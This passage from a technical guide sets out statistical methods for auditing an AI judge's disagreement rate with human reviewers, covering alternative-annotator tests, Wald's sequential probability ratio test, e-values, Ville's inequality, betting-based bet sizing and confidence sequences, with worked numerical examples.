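Li handles the problem more roughly, setting the bar 0.05 below the launch average on a quality scale from 0 to 1. This margin allows for noise in the launch estimate, but its size isn't based on an error probability.

A relative bar can also be too lenient. A judge that launches with a 9% disagreement rate and a tolerance of two percentage points can reach 11% without exceeding the bar, though the owners in the running example consider that rate unacceptable. If they reset the baseline after each retraining, a series of small increases in disagreement could pass unnoticed. A fixed bar is safer where the harm from errors is known.

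### How often people disagree with each other

If the bar is lower than the rate at which reviewers disagree with each other, even a perfect judge may be unable to meet it. Suppose each reviewer independently gives the wrong verdict on 4% of cases. Two reviewers then disagree on 7.7% of cases, and a perfect judge disagrees with a single reviewer on 4%, which is most of the disagreement that a 5% bar allows. Against the majority verdict of three reviewers, the perfect judge's disagreement rate falls to about 0.5%. The improvement is smaller in practice because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, but the written plan still has to say whether each label comes from one person or a panel.

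*DART* (2026) gives a typical comparison. On 200 cases, its judge agreed with the human consensus 82.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, while the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.72 with each other. The paper takes this as support for replacing manual annotation with the judge. But despite near-human agreement, the judge still disagreed with the consensus on 17.5% of cases, which may be far too many for a judge that approves risky actions. The acceptable rate depends on the consequences of errors, even though human disagreement helps show what rate is achievable.

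Kong and colleagues set a bar that depends on how much the human raters disagree. Each week they score the judge and every rater against the raters' majority verdict, and require the judge to score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. When a sample is harder, the raters disagree more and the requirement loosens. The rule is sensible, but it has two weaknesses as a test. With as few as three raters, the estimate of the standard deviation is very uncertain. Each rater also helps to form the majority, which raises the raters' scores relative to the judge's.

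### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid the second weakness by leaving out one annotator at a time. At least three people label the same cases, usually 50 to 100. For each person left out, the test works as follows:

1. On every case, score both the judge and that person by how well they match the remaining annotators.
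2. Record d = 1 if the person matches better, −1 if the judge does and 0 for a tie.
3. Count a win for the judge if the average of d is significantly below an allowance ε.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels, with suggested values of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2, a judge can pass even if the expert matches the other people better than the judge does in noticeably more cases than the reverse.

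At least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. Nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05, so ε also has to be fixed beforehand. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, set ε to 0, the strictest choice, and its combined judge still won against all three experts on 50 answers.

The approve-everything problem also occurs here. In one task about the consistency of summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a weak model that also gave mostly top scores, matched or beat the left-out annotator on 87% of cases, compared with about 45% for other models. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the cases when one label dominates.

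Other tests put the judge on the human panel. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces an annotator with the model and tests whether the panel's agreement stays about the same. An equivalence test like this also rejects a model that makes the panel agree more. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) rejects a model only for lowering agreement. It does not need the same people to label every case, so it suits audits with rotating reviewers. By default, it lets disagreement on a three-person panel rise by at most 10%, so if the human panel has an agreement score of 0.60, the panel with the judge must score at least 0.56.

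Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompting method. The second figure is inflated because it takes the best of up to five attempts. The strongest support for the test comes from an image dataset with known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

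Passing the test is weak evidence for a judge when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, even a random judge could pass when the human agreement score was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend a score of at least 0.2. Tests of this kind also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people.

All three tests are designed for a single analysis of a fixed set of cases, so they are better suited to deciding whether to launch a judge than to monitoring it afterward. But Calderon's version could be adapted for monitoring. Since (d + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1, a sequential test can check after each case whether its mean is below (1 + ε)/2.

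### The gap between the bars, and a budget for each error

The gap between the two bars, 5% for the alarm test and 10% for the clearance test in the running example, determines how many labels the audit needs. For a single look with a 5% chance of each error, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ the unacceptable one.

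| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Labels | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 290 | 15 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 6% | 5,600 | 281 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. A team with few reviewers therefore has to accept a wide gap, and the chance that a judge at 7% or 8% will keep running for a long time without a verdict.

The two errors harm different people, so each needs its own budget. The sequential tests in the next section measure evidence as wealth, which starts at 1. A test with error budget α rejects the claim it is testing when wealth reaches 1/α. A team might allow a 5% chance of a false alarm (a threshold of 20) and a 1% chance of a false clearance (a threshold of 100). Each label multiplies wealth by some factor, so the number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Clearing a good judge with a 1% budget takes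 about 50% more labels than with a 5% budget.

### Dividing a budget over topics

A judge can be good overall and bad in one area. If its disagreement rate rises from 5% to 20% in one of six equally common topics, the overall rate rises only to 7.5%. The section on telling a changed judge from changed cases gives experimental evidence of such missed declines. Omar and colleagues found a similar problem using conversations rated for safety. Four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups of raters.

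Testing each topic separately gives chance more opportunities. Six independent tests at 5% have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. With the Bonferroni correction, applied here to topics instead of looks, each topic gets an error budget of 0.05/6, or 0.83%, and its wealth has to reach

6 / 0.05 = 120

instead of 20. Li's monitor follows five quality scores in six topics with a total budget of 10%, so each of its 30 tests has a threshold of 300.

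The higher threshold requires about 60% more evidence. Having fewer labels per topic usually matters more, since 20 labels a day over six topics leaves three or four for each. The team can also divide the budget unevenly, for example by giving 2.5% to a topic where errors are dangerous and 0.5% to each of the other five, with thresholds of 40 and 200 respectively.

The team does not need to divide the clearance budget among the six topics if it clears the judge only when all of them pass. Wrongly clearing the judge would require a bad topic to pass its own test, and that test already limits the chance of this. The team needs to divide the budget only if it clears topics one by one and wants to limit the chance of wrongly clearing any of them.

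With many topics, Bonferroni thresholds become hard to reach. For judges used in several domains, Calderon and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. This criterion is easier to meet, but it doesn't limit the chance of making at least one wrong rejection. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) constructs joint confidence sets for several rates, but computing them can be infeasible.

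### Changes that void the guarantee

Some choices can change during the audit without harm, because the guarantee already allows for them:

| Change after labels have arrived | Effect |
|---|---|
| Looking more often, stopping early or continuing for longer | None |
| Comparing a confidence sequence with a different bar | The interval stays valid, but the verdict no longer refers to the agreed bar |
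| Changing the measure, the cost weights or the error budget | Voids the guarantee |
| Merging, splitting or dropping topics because of their results | Voids the guarantee |
| Starting to recheck only the labels that contradict the judge | Voids the guarantee |
| Changing the reviewers' guidelines | Starts a new question, which needs a new audit |

*Universal Inference* (2019) describes the property behind the second row. A confidence sequence covers the true value at all times simultaneously, including times chosen afterwards, and a team can test any set of values by checking whether it overlaps the sequence. A team that fails to show that the disagreement rate is below 10% can therefore still truthfully report that it is below 11%. But the team cannot call the judge cleared, because it chose 11% to fit the data.

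Selective rechecking is probably the easiest of these mistakes to make, because it looks like diligence. If a senior reviewer rechecks only the 14 disagreements among 200 labels and sides with the judge on four, the number of disagreements falls to ten. Nobody rechecks the 186 agreements, where the judge and the first reviewer may both be wrong, so the review can lower the number but not raise it. A fair second review covers a random sample of all labels. Alternatively, the team can include the rechecking rule in the definition of a human label from the start.

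A team can plan for some flexibility. Turner and Grünwald let the number of labels in each new batch depend on earlier results, as long as the team fixes that number before the batch begins. A team that expects new topics can also reserve part of its error budget, for example by giving five topics 0.8% each and keeping 1% for a sixth. When the sixth topic appears, its test starts with its first new label and uses a threshold of 100.

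## Sequential tests: from Wald's probability ratio to e-values

A sequential test keeps a running measure of the evidence and stops when that measure reaches a threshold. The oldest example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two exact disagreement rates, here 5% and 10%. Tests based on e-values generalise Wald's test and can reproduce his calculation exactly on labels coded as zeros and ones. They suit a judge in daily use because they need fewer assumptions and no planned end.

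### Wald's probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the method. Suppose the judge's disagreement rate is either 5% or 10%. After n labels with D disagreements, the team calculates how many times more probable these labels are at a rate of 10% than at 5%:

R = (0.10/0.05)ᴰ × (0.90/0.95)ⁿ⁻ᴰ = 2ᴰ × 0.947ⁿ⁻ᴰ

The ratio R starts at 1. Each disagreement doubles it and each agreement lowers it by about 5%. R is the reciprocal of the Bayes factor from the section on repeated checking, but Wald used it to limit the two error rates and needed no prior. The team raises the alarm when R reaches an upper boundary B, clears the judge when R falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise waits for the next label.

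The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* derives the boundaries from the error rates. Let α be the chance of a false alarm for a 5% judge and β the chance of a false clearance for a 10% judge. Every sequence of labels that ends in an alarm is at least B times as probable for the 10% judge as for the 5% judge. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Bα. Every sequence that ends in a clearance is at most A times as probable for the 10% judge, so β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald treated both inequalities as equalities. With α = 5% and β = 10%, this gives

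B = (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18

A = β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105

The average number of labels follows from the logarithm of R, which changes by +0.693 with each disagreement and −0.054 with each agreement. For a 10% judge the average change per label is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or 0.0207. For a 5% judge it is −0.0167. The logarithm starts at 0 and has to reach ln 18 = 2.89 or ln 0.105 = −2.25. By a result known as Wald's lemma, the average number of labels times the average change per label equals the average final value, so the test needs on average

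(0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25) / 0.0207 = 115 labels if the rate is 10%

(0.95 × 2.25 − 0.05 × 2.89) / 0.0167 = 119 labels if the rate is 5%

A single test with the same error rates needs about 221 labels, which take about eleven days to collect, while Wald's test finishes in about six days on average.

These averages are slightly too low because the ratio rarely stops exactly on a boundary. If R is 17, one more disagreement takes it to 34, well past the upper boundary of 18. Accounting for this overshoot raises both averages to roughly 125 labels and lowers the false-alarm rate to about 4%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the approximate boundaries guarantee neither the stated error rates nor the smallest possible average. The inequalities alone guarantee only that false alarms stay below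 1/18, or 5.6%, and false clearances below 10.5%. To guarantee limits of 5% and 10%, a team can move the boundaries to 20 and 0.10, which adds about five labels on average.

### How much the test saves, and when it does not

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer labels on average under either hypothesis. Such a test therefore can't need fewer labels on average for the 5% judge, even if it uses more for the 10% judge.

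The average reduction in sample size, compared with a fixed-size test, depends on the error rates. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated it for a continuous process that approximates many tests of this kind. When the two error rates are equal, the average reduction is 46% for error rates of 10%, 51% for 5% and 58% for 1%. It always lies between 36% and 75% in the equal case, and reaching 70% requires error rates of about two in ten million. When the error rates are unequal, there is no such minimum, and the reduction can be close to zero if both rates are very small.

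These figures are averages over many audits. A single audit may need well over 221 labels because the test has no upper limit on their number, although it is certain to end eventually.

A more serious limitation is that Wald and Wolfowitz's result covers only the two rates in the test. For a judge with a rate of about 7.2%, the logarithm of the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall. Wald's test then takes about 174 labels on average and ends in an alarm about 44% of the time, so the team learns little from either verdict. With the test's error rates set at 0.1% in each direction, the same judge would require about 1,270 labels on average, more than the 1,025 of a fixed-size test.

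Gary Lorden proposed a remedy that, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, comes close to minimising the worst-case average number of labels when the test's own error rates are small. It runs two one-sided tests at once, one of the 5% rate and one of the 10% rate, both against a third rate between them. The first test to finish determines the result. The paired alarm and clearance tests later in this section have the same structure.

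Wald's ratio also requires the full probability distribution of a label under each hypothesis. For independent zeros and ones with a constant rate, the rate determines that distribution. But a cost-weighted loss with values of 0, 1/3 and 1 can have a mean of 0.05 because of many wrongful rejections or a few misses, so the mean alone does not determine the ratio. A test for such losses needs a measure of evidence that requires specifying only their mean.

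### E-values, test supermartingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. One example is the factor by which a single label multiplies Wald's ratio. If the judge disagrees with human labels 5% of the time, this factor is 2 with probability 0.05 (a disagreement) and 0.947 with probability 0.95 (an agreement), so its average is exactly 1. Lower disagreement rates give lower averages, such as 0.98 at 3%. The factor is therefore an e-value for the hypothesis "the disagreement rate is at most 5%".

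*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains e-values as bets. A gambler pays 1 unit for a ticket that will pay out the e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the ticket pays out at most 1 unit on average, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and puts all the money into a new bet before each label arrives, so the wealth after n labels is the product of the n e-values.

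Write Wₙ for that wealth. It is a test supermartingale if it starts at 1, never falls below 0, and satisfies

E[Wₙ | the first n − 1 labels] ≤ Wₙ₋₁

under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. In words, whatever has happened so far, the gambler can't expect to be richer after the next label. If the two sides are always equal, the game is exactly fair and the process is a test martingale. Wald's ratio is a test martingale for a judge at exactly 5% and a supermartingale for any better judge.

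An e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales. For example, if a gambler plays a separate game against each distribution in the hypothesis, the lowest wealth across the games is an e-process but may not be a supermartingale. Ramdas and colleagues show that some hypotheses, such as the claim that the order of the data carries no information, require these more general e-processes because no useful supermartingale exists for them. An audit of a mean can use the simpler supermartingales.

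### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville, a French mathematician, showed in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has little chance of ever becoming rich. If W is a test supermartingale, then

P(Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let the gambler stop betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, and keep the money from then on. Stopping is an allowed strategy and no step of the game favours the gambler, so after n labels the expected wealth is still at most 1.
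2. If wealth reached 1/α at any point up to label n, the gambler now holds at least 1/α. Otherwise the gambler holds at least 0. The expected wealth is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of having reached 1/α by label n.
3. Together these give P(reaching 1/α by label n) × 1/α ≤ 1, so the probability is at most α. This holds for every n, however large, and so for the whole unlimited stream.

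The second step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Ville's result extends it from one moment to all moments, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states it for e-processes too. Because of this result, a 5% limit on false alarms gives a threshold of 20. The team can check the evidence after every label, skip a week or continue for years, and the chance of ever raising an alarm about an acceptable judge stays at or below 5%.

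Wald's upper boundary, (1 − β)/α, is also 20 when β = 0 and α = 0.05. A test with β = 0 never accepts the hypothesis it is testing, but either rejects it or keeps going. If the evidence grows steadily when the hypothesis is false, the test is certain to reject it eventually, which statisticians call having power one. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) contrasts these one-sided tests with Wald's, where both error rates determine the stopping rule from the start.

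Ville's inequality is slightly cautious because the ratio usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, which is also why Wald's averages are slightly too low. For a judge that disagrees with the human labels 5% of the time, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is about 4%, below the 5% that the inequality allows. Fischer and Ramdas reduce this overshoot. Suppose wealth is 12, so that a disagreement would raise it to 24 when 20 is enough. Their test caps the payout at 20, which lets it leave the gambler with 11.58 instead of 11.37 after an agreement. The game is still fair, since 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 11.58 is 12, and later alarms come a little sooner. A team that knows its audit will end at a certain label can also lower the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold for a limited number of looks can be below 1/α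 if the team can calculate how the process behaves under the hypothesis.

### The ratio as a bet on the mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build a game that depends only on the mean. Let m be the bar and X the next label, and multiply wealth by

1 + λ(X − m)

The number λ is the size of the bet. If λ is positive, the gambler gains when X is above m and loses when X is below it. If the disagreement rate is p, the expected factor is 1 + λ(p − m), which is at most 1 when p is at most m, so wealth is a test supermartingale for the hypothesis "the rate is at most m". To keep wealth from going negative, λ must not exceed 1/m, which is 20 for a bar of 5%.

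Wald's ratio is one of these bets. Take m = 0.05 and λ = 1/0.95 = 1.053:

- After a disagreement, the factor is 1 + 1.053 × 0.95 = 2.
- After an agreement, the factor is 1 − 1.053 × 0.05 = 0.947.

In general, the ratio that compares a rate q with the bar m is the bet with λ = (q − m)/(m(1 − m)). The betting form also works for a weighted loss, and the team doesn't need to know how often each kind of error occurs. With the same λ and a bar of 0.05 on the mean loss, a missed violation (X = 1) doubles wealth, a wrongful rejection (X = 1/3) multiplies it by 1.30, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.947.

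Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that every test martingale for the mean of a bounded quantity has this form for some choice of bets. Designing one therefore only requires deciding how much to bet.

### Betting against an unacceptable judge

To clear a judge, the gambler bets against the hypothesis "the disagreement rate is at least 10%". Here agreements have to pay, so the factor is

1 + λ(0.10 − X)

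with λ between 0 and 1/0.90, or 1.111. The ratio that compares 5% with 10% corresponds to λ = 0.556. Each agreement multiplies wealth by 1.056 and each disagreement halves it. With a false-clearance budget of 5%, the threshold is again 20, and an unbroken run of agreements reaches it at label 56, because 1.056⁵⁵ is 19.6 and 1.056⁵⁶ is 20.6.

A gambler who stakes everything (λ = 1.111) multiplies their wealth by 1.111 with each agreement, so 29 agreements in a row bring it to 21, sooner than a smaller bet would. But the first disagreement reduces the wealth to 0. The gambler then has nothing left to bet, so no later evidence can clear the judge. A judge that disagrees with the human labels 5% of the time will have a disagreement within the first 29 labels in 77% of audits, and in those audits the all-in bet never clears it.

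In the section on repeated checking, the team that cleared its judge at label 29 was in effect making this all-in bet. Its mistake was giving itself new chances at labels 46 and 61 after losing the stake.

### How much to stake

Maximizing expected wealth means betting everything on each label. If the judge has a 5% error rate, this all-in clearance bet has an expected wealth of about 223 units after 100 labels, but the bettor has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing and only a 0.6% chance of holding more than 37,000 units.

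A better aim is the largest expected logarithm of wealth. Wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and over many labels the sum comes close to the number of labels times the average logarithm per label. John Kelly proposed this criterion for gambling in 1956. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, for independent labels with a constant distribution it also gives, when α is small, nearly the shortest average time to reach the threshold. For the clearance bet, the growth per label at a true rate p is

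g(λ) = (1 − p) ln(1 + 0.10λ) + p ln(1 − 0.90λ)

and the best stake is λ = (0.10 − p)/0.09. At p = 5%, this is 0.556, so the likelihood ratio is the best bet when the guess about the true rate is correct. Dividing ln 20 by g gives the approximate average number of labels for a clearance:

| Stake λ | Wealth after an agreement | Wealth after a disagreement | Labels to clear a 5% judge | Labels to clear a 2% judge |
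|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.025 | × 0.775 | 280 | 157 |
| 0.556 (best for 5%) | × 1.056 | × 0.5 | 179 | 77 |
| 0.889 (best for 2%) | × 1.089 | × 0.2 | 7,000 | 58 |
| 1.111 (all-in) | × 1.111 | × 0 | 29, or never | 29, or never |

Betting too much does more harm than betting too little. A bet less than half the best size still clears the 5% judge in 14 days, but one 60% too large takes about a year. If the team is unsure of the true rate, it should therefore choose the smaller bet.

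It can also learn the size from the labels. In the plug-in method, the team estimates the disagreement rate before each label and places the bet that would be best if the estimate were correct. The raw share of disagreements is a dangerous estimate. After a run of agreements it is 0, and the best clearance bet for a judge that never disagrees is the all-in bet. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate, for example by adding a few imaginary labels. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a formula that also works for weighted losses. For the alarm bet it is

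λ = (μ̂ − m) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − m)²)

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the past labels. The bet grows when the past mean is far from the bar and when the labels vary little. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cap it at a half or three-quarters of the all-in stake. For the clearance test in the example, half of the all-in stake is 0.556, the same as Wald's ratio.

The mixture method divides the starting capital among several fixed bets and adds up their results. Suppose half goes on the bet that is best for 5% and half on the one that is best for 2%. Each bet then needs to grow at most twice as much as it would alone, because multiplying half the capital by 40 yields 20 times the full starting amount. A 5% judge takes up to about 221 labels instead of 179, and a 2% judge up to about 72 instead of 77. Since the mixture can add many more labels for the 5% judge than it saves for the 2% judge,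 a single bet aimed at 5% seems better in this example unless the team expects a much better judge. The team must fix the shares before it sees any labels.

The monitoring software described in GLIDE's guide *Monitors* extends the mixture idea by averaging over every bet size from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so there is no need to choose one. According to the guide, however, a mixture tuned to the expected length of the audit is more sensitive. The software treats the average of each batch of labels as one observation and uses an exponential formula in place of the product above. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas say that such formulas lose some wealth on average even when the rate is exactly at the bar, and therefore tend to need more data.

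Evidence from audits of AI systems suggests that learning the bet works better when the size of the problem is unknown. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) searched for weak spots in a simulated question-answering system, with 100 runs per setting, in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Tests that estimated the failure rate as they went generally found the weak spots more often than tests with a fixed rate. Results were similar for a language model that extracted social information from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. These tests had to find the weak categories as well as measure them, so learning the bet could help more than in an audit with one threshold and a plausible guess about the failure rate.

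### Eight labels by hand

The table shows four accounts over eight labels, two of which are disagreements. The plug-in account bets on the alarm side. It estimates the disagreement rate as (2 + D)/(20 + n) after n labels with D disagreements, as if the audit had begun with 20 imaginary labels, 2 of them disagreements.

| Label | Result | Alarm, fixed bet | Alarm, plug-in | Clearance, fixed bet | Clearance, all-in |
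|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 2 | agree | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 3 | agree | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| 4 | disagree | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 5 | agree | 1.61 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 6 | agree | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 7 | disagree | 3.05 | 2.96 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8 | agree | 2.89 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 0 |

Before label 4, the plug-in estimate has fallen from 10% to 2/23, or 8.7%, so this account's bet is smaller than the fixed account's. The disagreement at label 4 multiplies its wealth by 0.087/0.05 = 1.74 instead of 2. The estimate then rises to 12.5%, and the bets get larger. If the judge had agreed on the first 20 labels, the estimate would have fallen to 2/40, the 5% bar, and betting would have stopped until the estimate rose again.

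After two disagreements in eight labels, the alarm wealth is 2.9, far below the threshold of 20. If a judge disagreed with people on 30% of cases, the fixed bet's wealth would reach 20 after about a day's labels on average.

### Running the alarm and clearance tests together

With the two fixed bets, clearance wealth is always 1 divided by alarm wealth, as the table shows. Both depend only on the number of labels and disagreements, so the team can work out the limits in advance. With a 5% budget for each error, they are:

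| Labels so far | Alarm at | Clear at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 or more disagreements | not yet possible |
| 60 | 9 or more | 0 |
| 100 | 12 or more | 3 or fewer |
| 200 | 19 or more | 10 or fewer |
| 300 | 26 or more | 17 or fewer |

With a single look on day ten, the audit could raise an alarm at 16 disagreements or clear the judge at 12. Unlimited looking requires three more disagreements for an alarm that day and two fewer for a clearance, but most audits end sooner. Ignoring overshoot, the first verdict comes after an average of about 130 labels for a 10% judge and 160 for a 5% judge, compared with 290 for a single look with the same error rates.

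Each test can use its own full error budget, and the two budgets can differ. As Zhou and colleagues point out for a similar pair, at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, so at most one of the tests can make an error. An alarm is an error only if the rate is at most 5%, and a clearance only if it is at least 10%, so neither is an error when the rate is between the two.

The two tests can also use different bets. A team might use Wald's fixed bet for clearance, because it knows what rate to expect from a good judge, and a plug-in bet for the alarm, because a failing judge could have any rate. The two wealths are then no longer reciprocals, but each test's guarantee still holds.

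Unlike Wald's test, the pair can continue after the first verdict. After a clearance, the team can keep the alarm account running, and its 5% limit on false alarms still holds for the whole stream. That account will have lost most of its wealth while the judge was doing well, a problem discussed in the section on catching a decline. Running one such test for every possible bar produces a confidence sequence, which the next section covers.

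### What the guarantee requires

For the alarm test, the guarantee rests on three conditions:

1. Every label lies between 0 and 1, or within other limits known in advance.
2. Given everything seen so far, the expected value of the next label is at most m whenever the hypothesis is true.
3. The bet is predictable, so that λ for the next label depends only on earlier ones.

The clearance test needs the same conditions, with "at least" in place of "at most" in the second.

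The labels don't have to be independent or follow the same distribution. Cases can be easy on Monday and hard on Tuesday, as long as the chance of disagreement stays at or below 5% on both days. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each bet before choosing the next distribution, provided that distribution keeps to the stated mean. A bet based on a poor guess about the true rate delays the verdict, but the chance of a wrong verdict stays within the chosen limit.

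The second condition fails more easily than it may seem. Suppose labels arrive in pairs from nearly identical cases, so that the judge either agrees on both or disagrees on both. Its disagreement rate is exactly 5%, but after a disagreement on the first case of a pair, the second is certain to follow. With Wald's bet, the expected factor for a pair is

0.05 × 2² + 0.95 × 0.947² = 1.053

so expected wealth grows by about 5% with every pair, although the judge is acceptable. After 100 pairs it is about 169, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The team can avoid this by labelling only one case from each group, or by treating the average of the group as a single label, since that average also lies between 0 and 1.

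The condition also applies to the rate at each moment, not the average over the audit. A judge that disagrees on 3% of cases in one month and 7% in the next averages 5%, but it violates the hypothesis in the second month, so an alarm in that month is not a false alarm.

Breaking the third condition invalidates the test. If a team could bet nothing on every agreement and λ = 1.053 on every disagreement, its wealth would double with each disagreement and never fall. Five disagreements would take it past 20, and an acceptable judge with a 5% disagreement rate reaches five after about 100 labels on average. A team makes a milder version of the same mistake if it tries several bet sizes on the labels it already has and reports the one with the most wealth. When 20 labels arrive together, the team can either set one bet for the whole day beforehand or process the labels in an order fixed before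 anyone has seen the verdicts, updating the bet after each one.

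## Confidence sequences for the disagreement rate

A sequential test compares the disagreement rate with one threshold. Running such a test for every possible threshold at once gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that the team computes, one after each label. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For 10 disagreements in 200 labels, a simple confidence sequence gives 1.3% to 12.3%, while the ordinary exact interval gives 2.4% to 9.0%. Only the ordinary interval excludes the unacceptable rate of 10%.

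### Where "for all n" stands

Write Iₙ for the interval after n labels and p for the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval satisfies

for all n: P(p lies in Iₙ) ≥ 0.95

and a confidence sequence satisfies

P(for all n: p lies in Iₙ) ≥ 0.95

Suppose many teams audit judges in the same way. With ordinary 95% intervals, about 95% of the teams have a correct interval on any given day, but the share that has had a wrong interval at least once keeps growing. With 95% confidence sequences, at least 95% of the teams never have a wrong interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967.

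### One test for each candidate rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build a confidence sequence out of the betting tests from the previous section:

1. For every candidate rate m between 0 and 1, open an account with 1 unit and bet against the claim that the rate is m.
2. After each label, update all the accounts.
3. Report the candidates whose wealth is below 20.

These infinitely many tests need no Bonferroni correction, because only one candidate is the true rate and the interval misses it only if that candidate's account reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%.

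For zeros and ones, a convenient bet is the beta-binomial mixture, which in its simplest form goes back to Ville. It divides the probability of the labels, averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, by their probability at the candidate rate m. After n labels with D disagreements, the wealth is

W(m) = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, D) × mᴰ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᴰ]

where C(n, D) is the number of ways to choose D labels out of n. This is the two-cell version of Lindon and Malek's formula for a table of four counts. It is also a plug-in bet that always estimates the rate as (D + 1)/(n + 2), as if the audit had begun with one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement.

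With 10 disagreements in 200 labels, the accounts stand as follows:

| Candidate rate | Wealth | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | No |
| 2% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.04 | Yes |
| 10% | 1.1 | Yes |
| 12% | 12.6 | Yes |
| 13% | 50 | No |

Wealth equals 20 at rates of 1.29% and 12.34%, which are the ends of the interval.

The mixture's wealth of 1.1 against a 10% rate is surprisingly low, since the fixed clearance bet from the previous section holds about 28 units on the same 200 labels and clears the judge. The fixed bet was aimed at a judge with a 5% rate, but the mixture spreads its capital evenly over all rates, so most of it goes to rates above 15%, which these labels make very implausible. A team that only needs to know whether the judge beats one bar should therefore run the test for that bar, and use the confidence sequence when it wants to report a range.

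### Why the intervals narrow slowly

The half-width of an ordinary 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a label divided by √n. A confidence sequence needs a multiple that grows with n, because the law of the iterated logarithm rules out any fixed multiple.

The slowest possible growth is proportional to √(ln ln n). Mixtures grow a little faster, in proportion to √(ln n), but they can be narrower at practical sample sizes. Howard and colleagues find that a mixture tuned to 300 observations stays narrower than a bound with the slowest possible growth over about three orders of magnitude of sample size. They prefer the mixture for most experiments, which seldom run for more than 100 times their shortest useful length.

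In the normal approximation, a well-tuned mixture has a half-width of about 3.0 standard errors at its best point, so it needs about 2.4 times as many labels to match the width of an ordinary interval. This comparison makes the sequence look worse than it is, because it ignores that the team can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough to answer its question.

Correcting ordinary intervals for repeated looks can make them looser than a confidence sequence. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a normal-approximation lower bound after every 25 observations, dividing the error budget over an unlimited number of looks. Their betting-based bound was tighter at every sample size they considered, and it could also be checked between batches.

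### Tuning to an expected number of labels

A sequence that is narrower at 200 labels has to be wider at some other point. Howard and colleagues give each mixture a setting that determines where it is narrowest. In their version of the beta-binomial mixture, the bets against m concentrate on rates near m instead of covering everything from 0 to 1. For a 95% sequence that should be narrowest at about N labels, this amounts to starting each account with

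K = N/8.2 − 1

imaginary labels, a share m of them disagreements. For N = 200, K is about 23. The wealth against m is then

W(m) = B(Km + D, K(1 − m) + n − D) / [B(Km, K(1 − m)) × mᴰ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᴰ]

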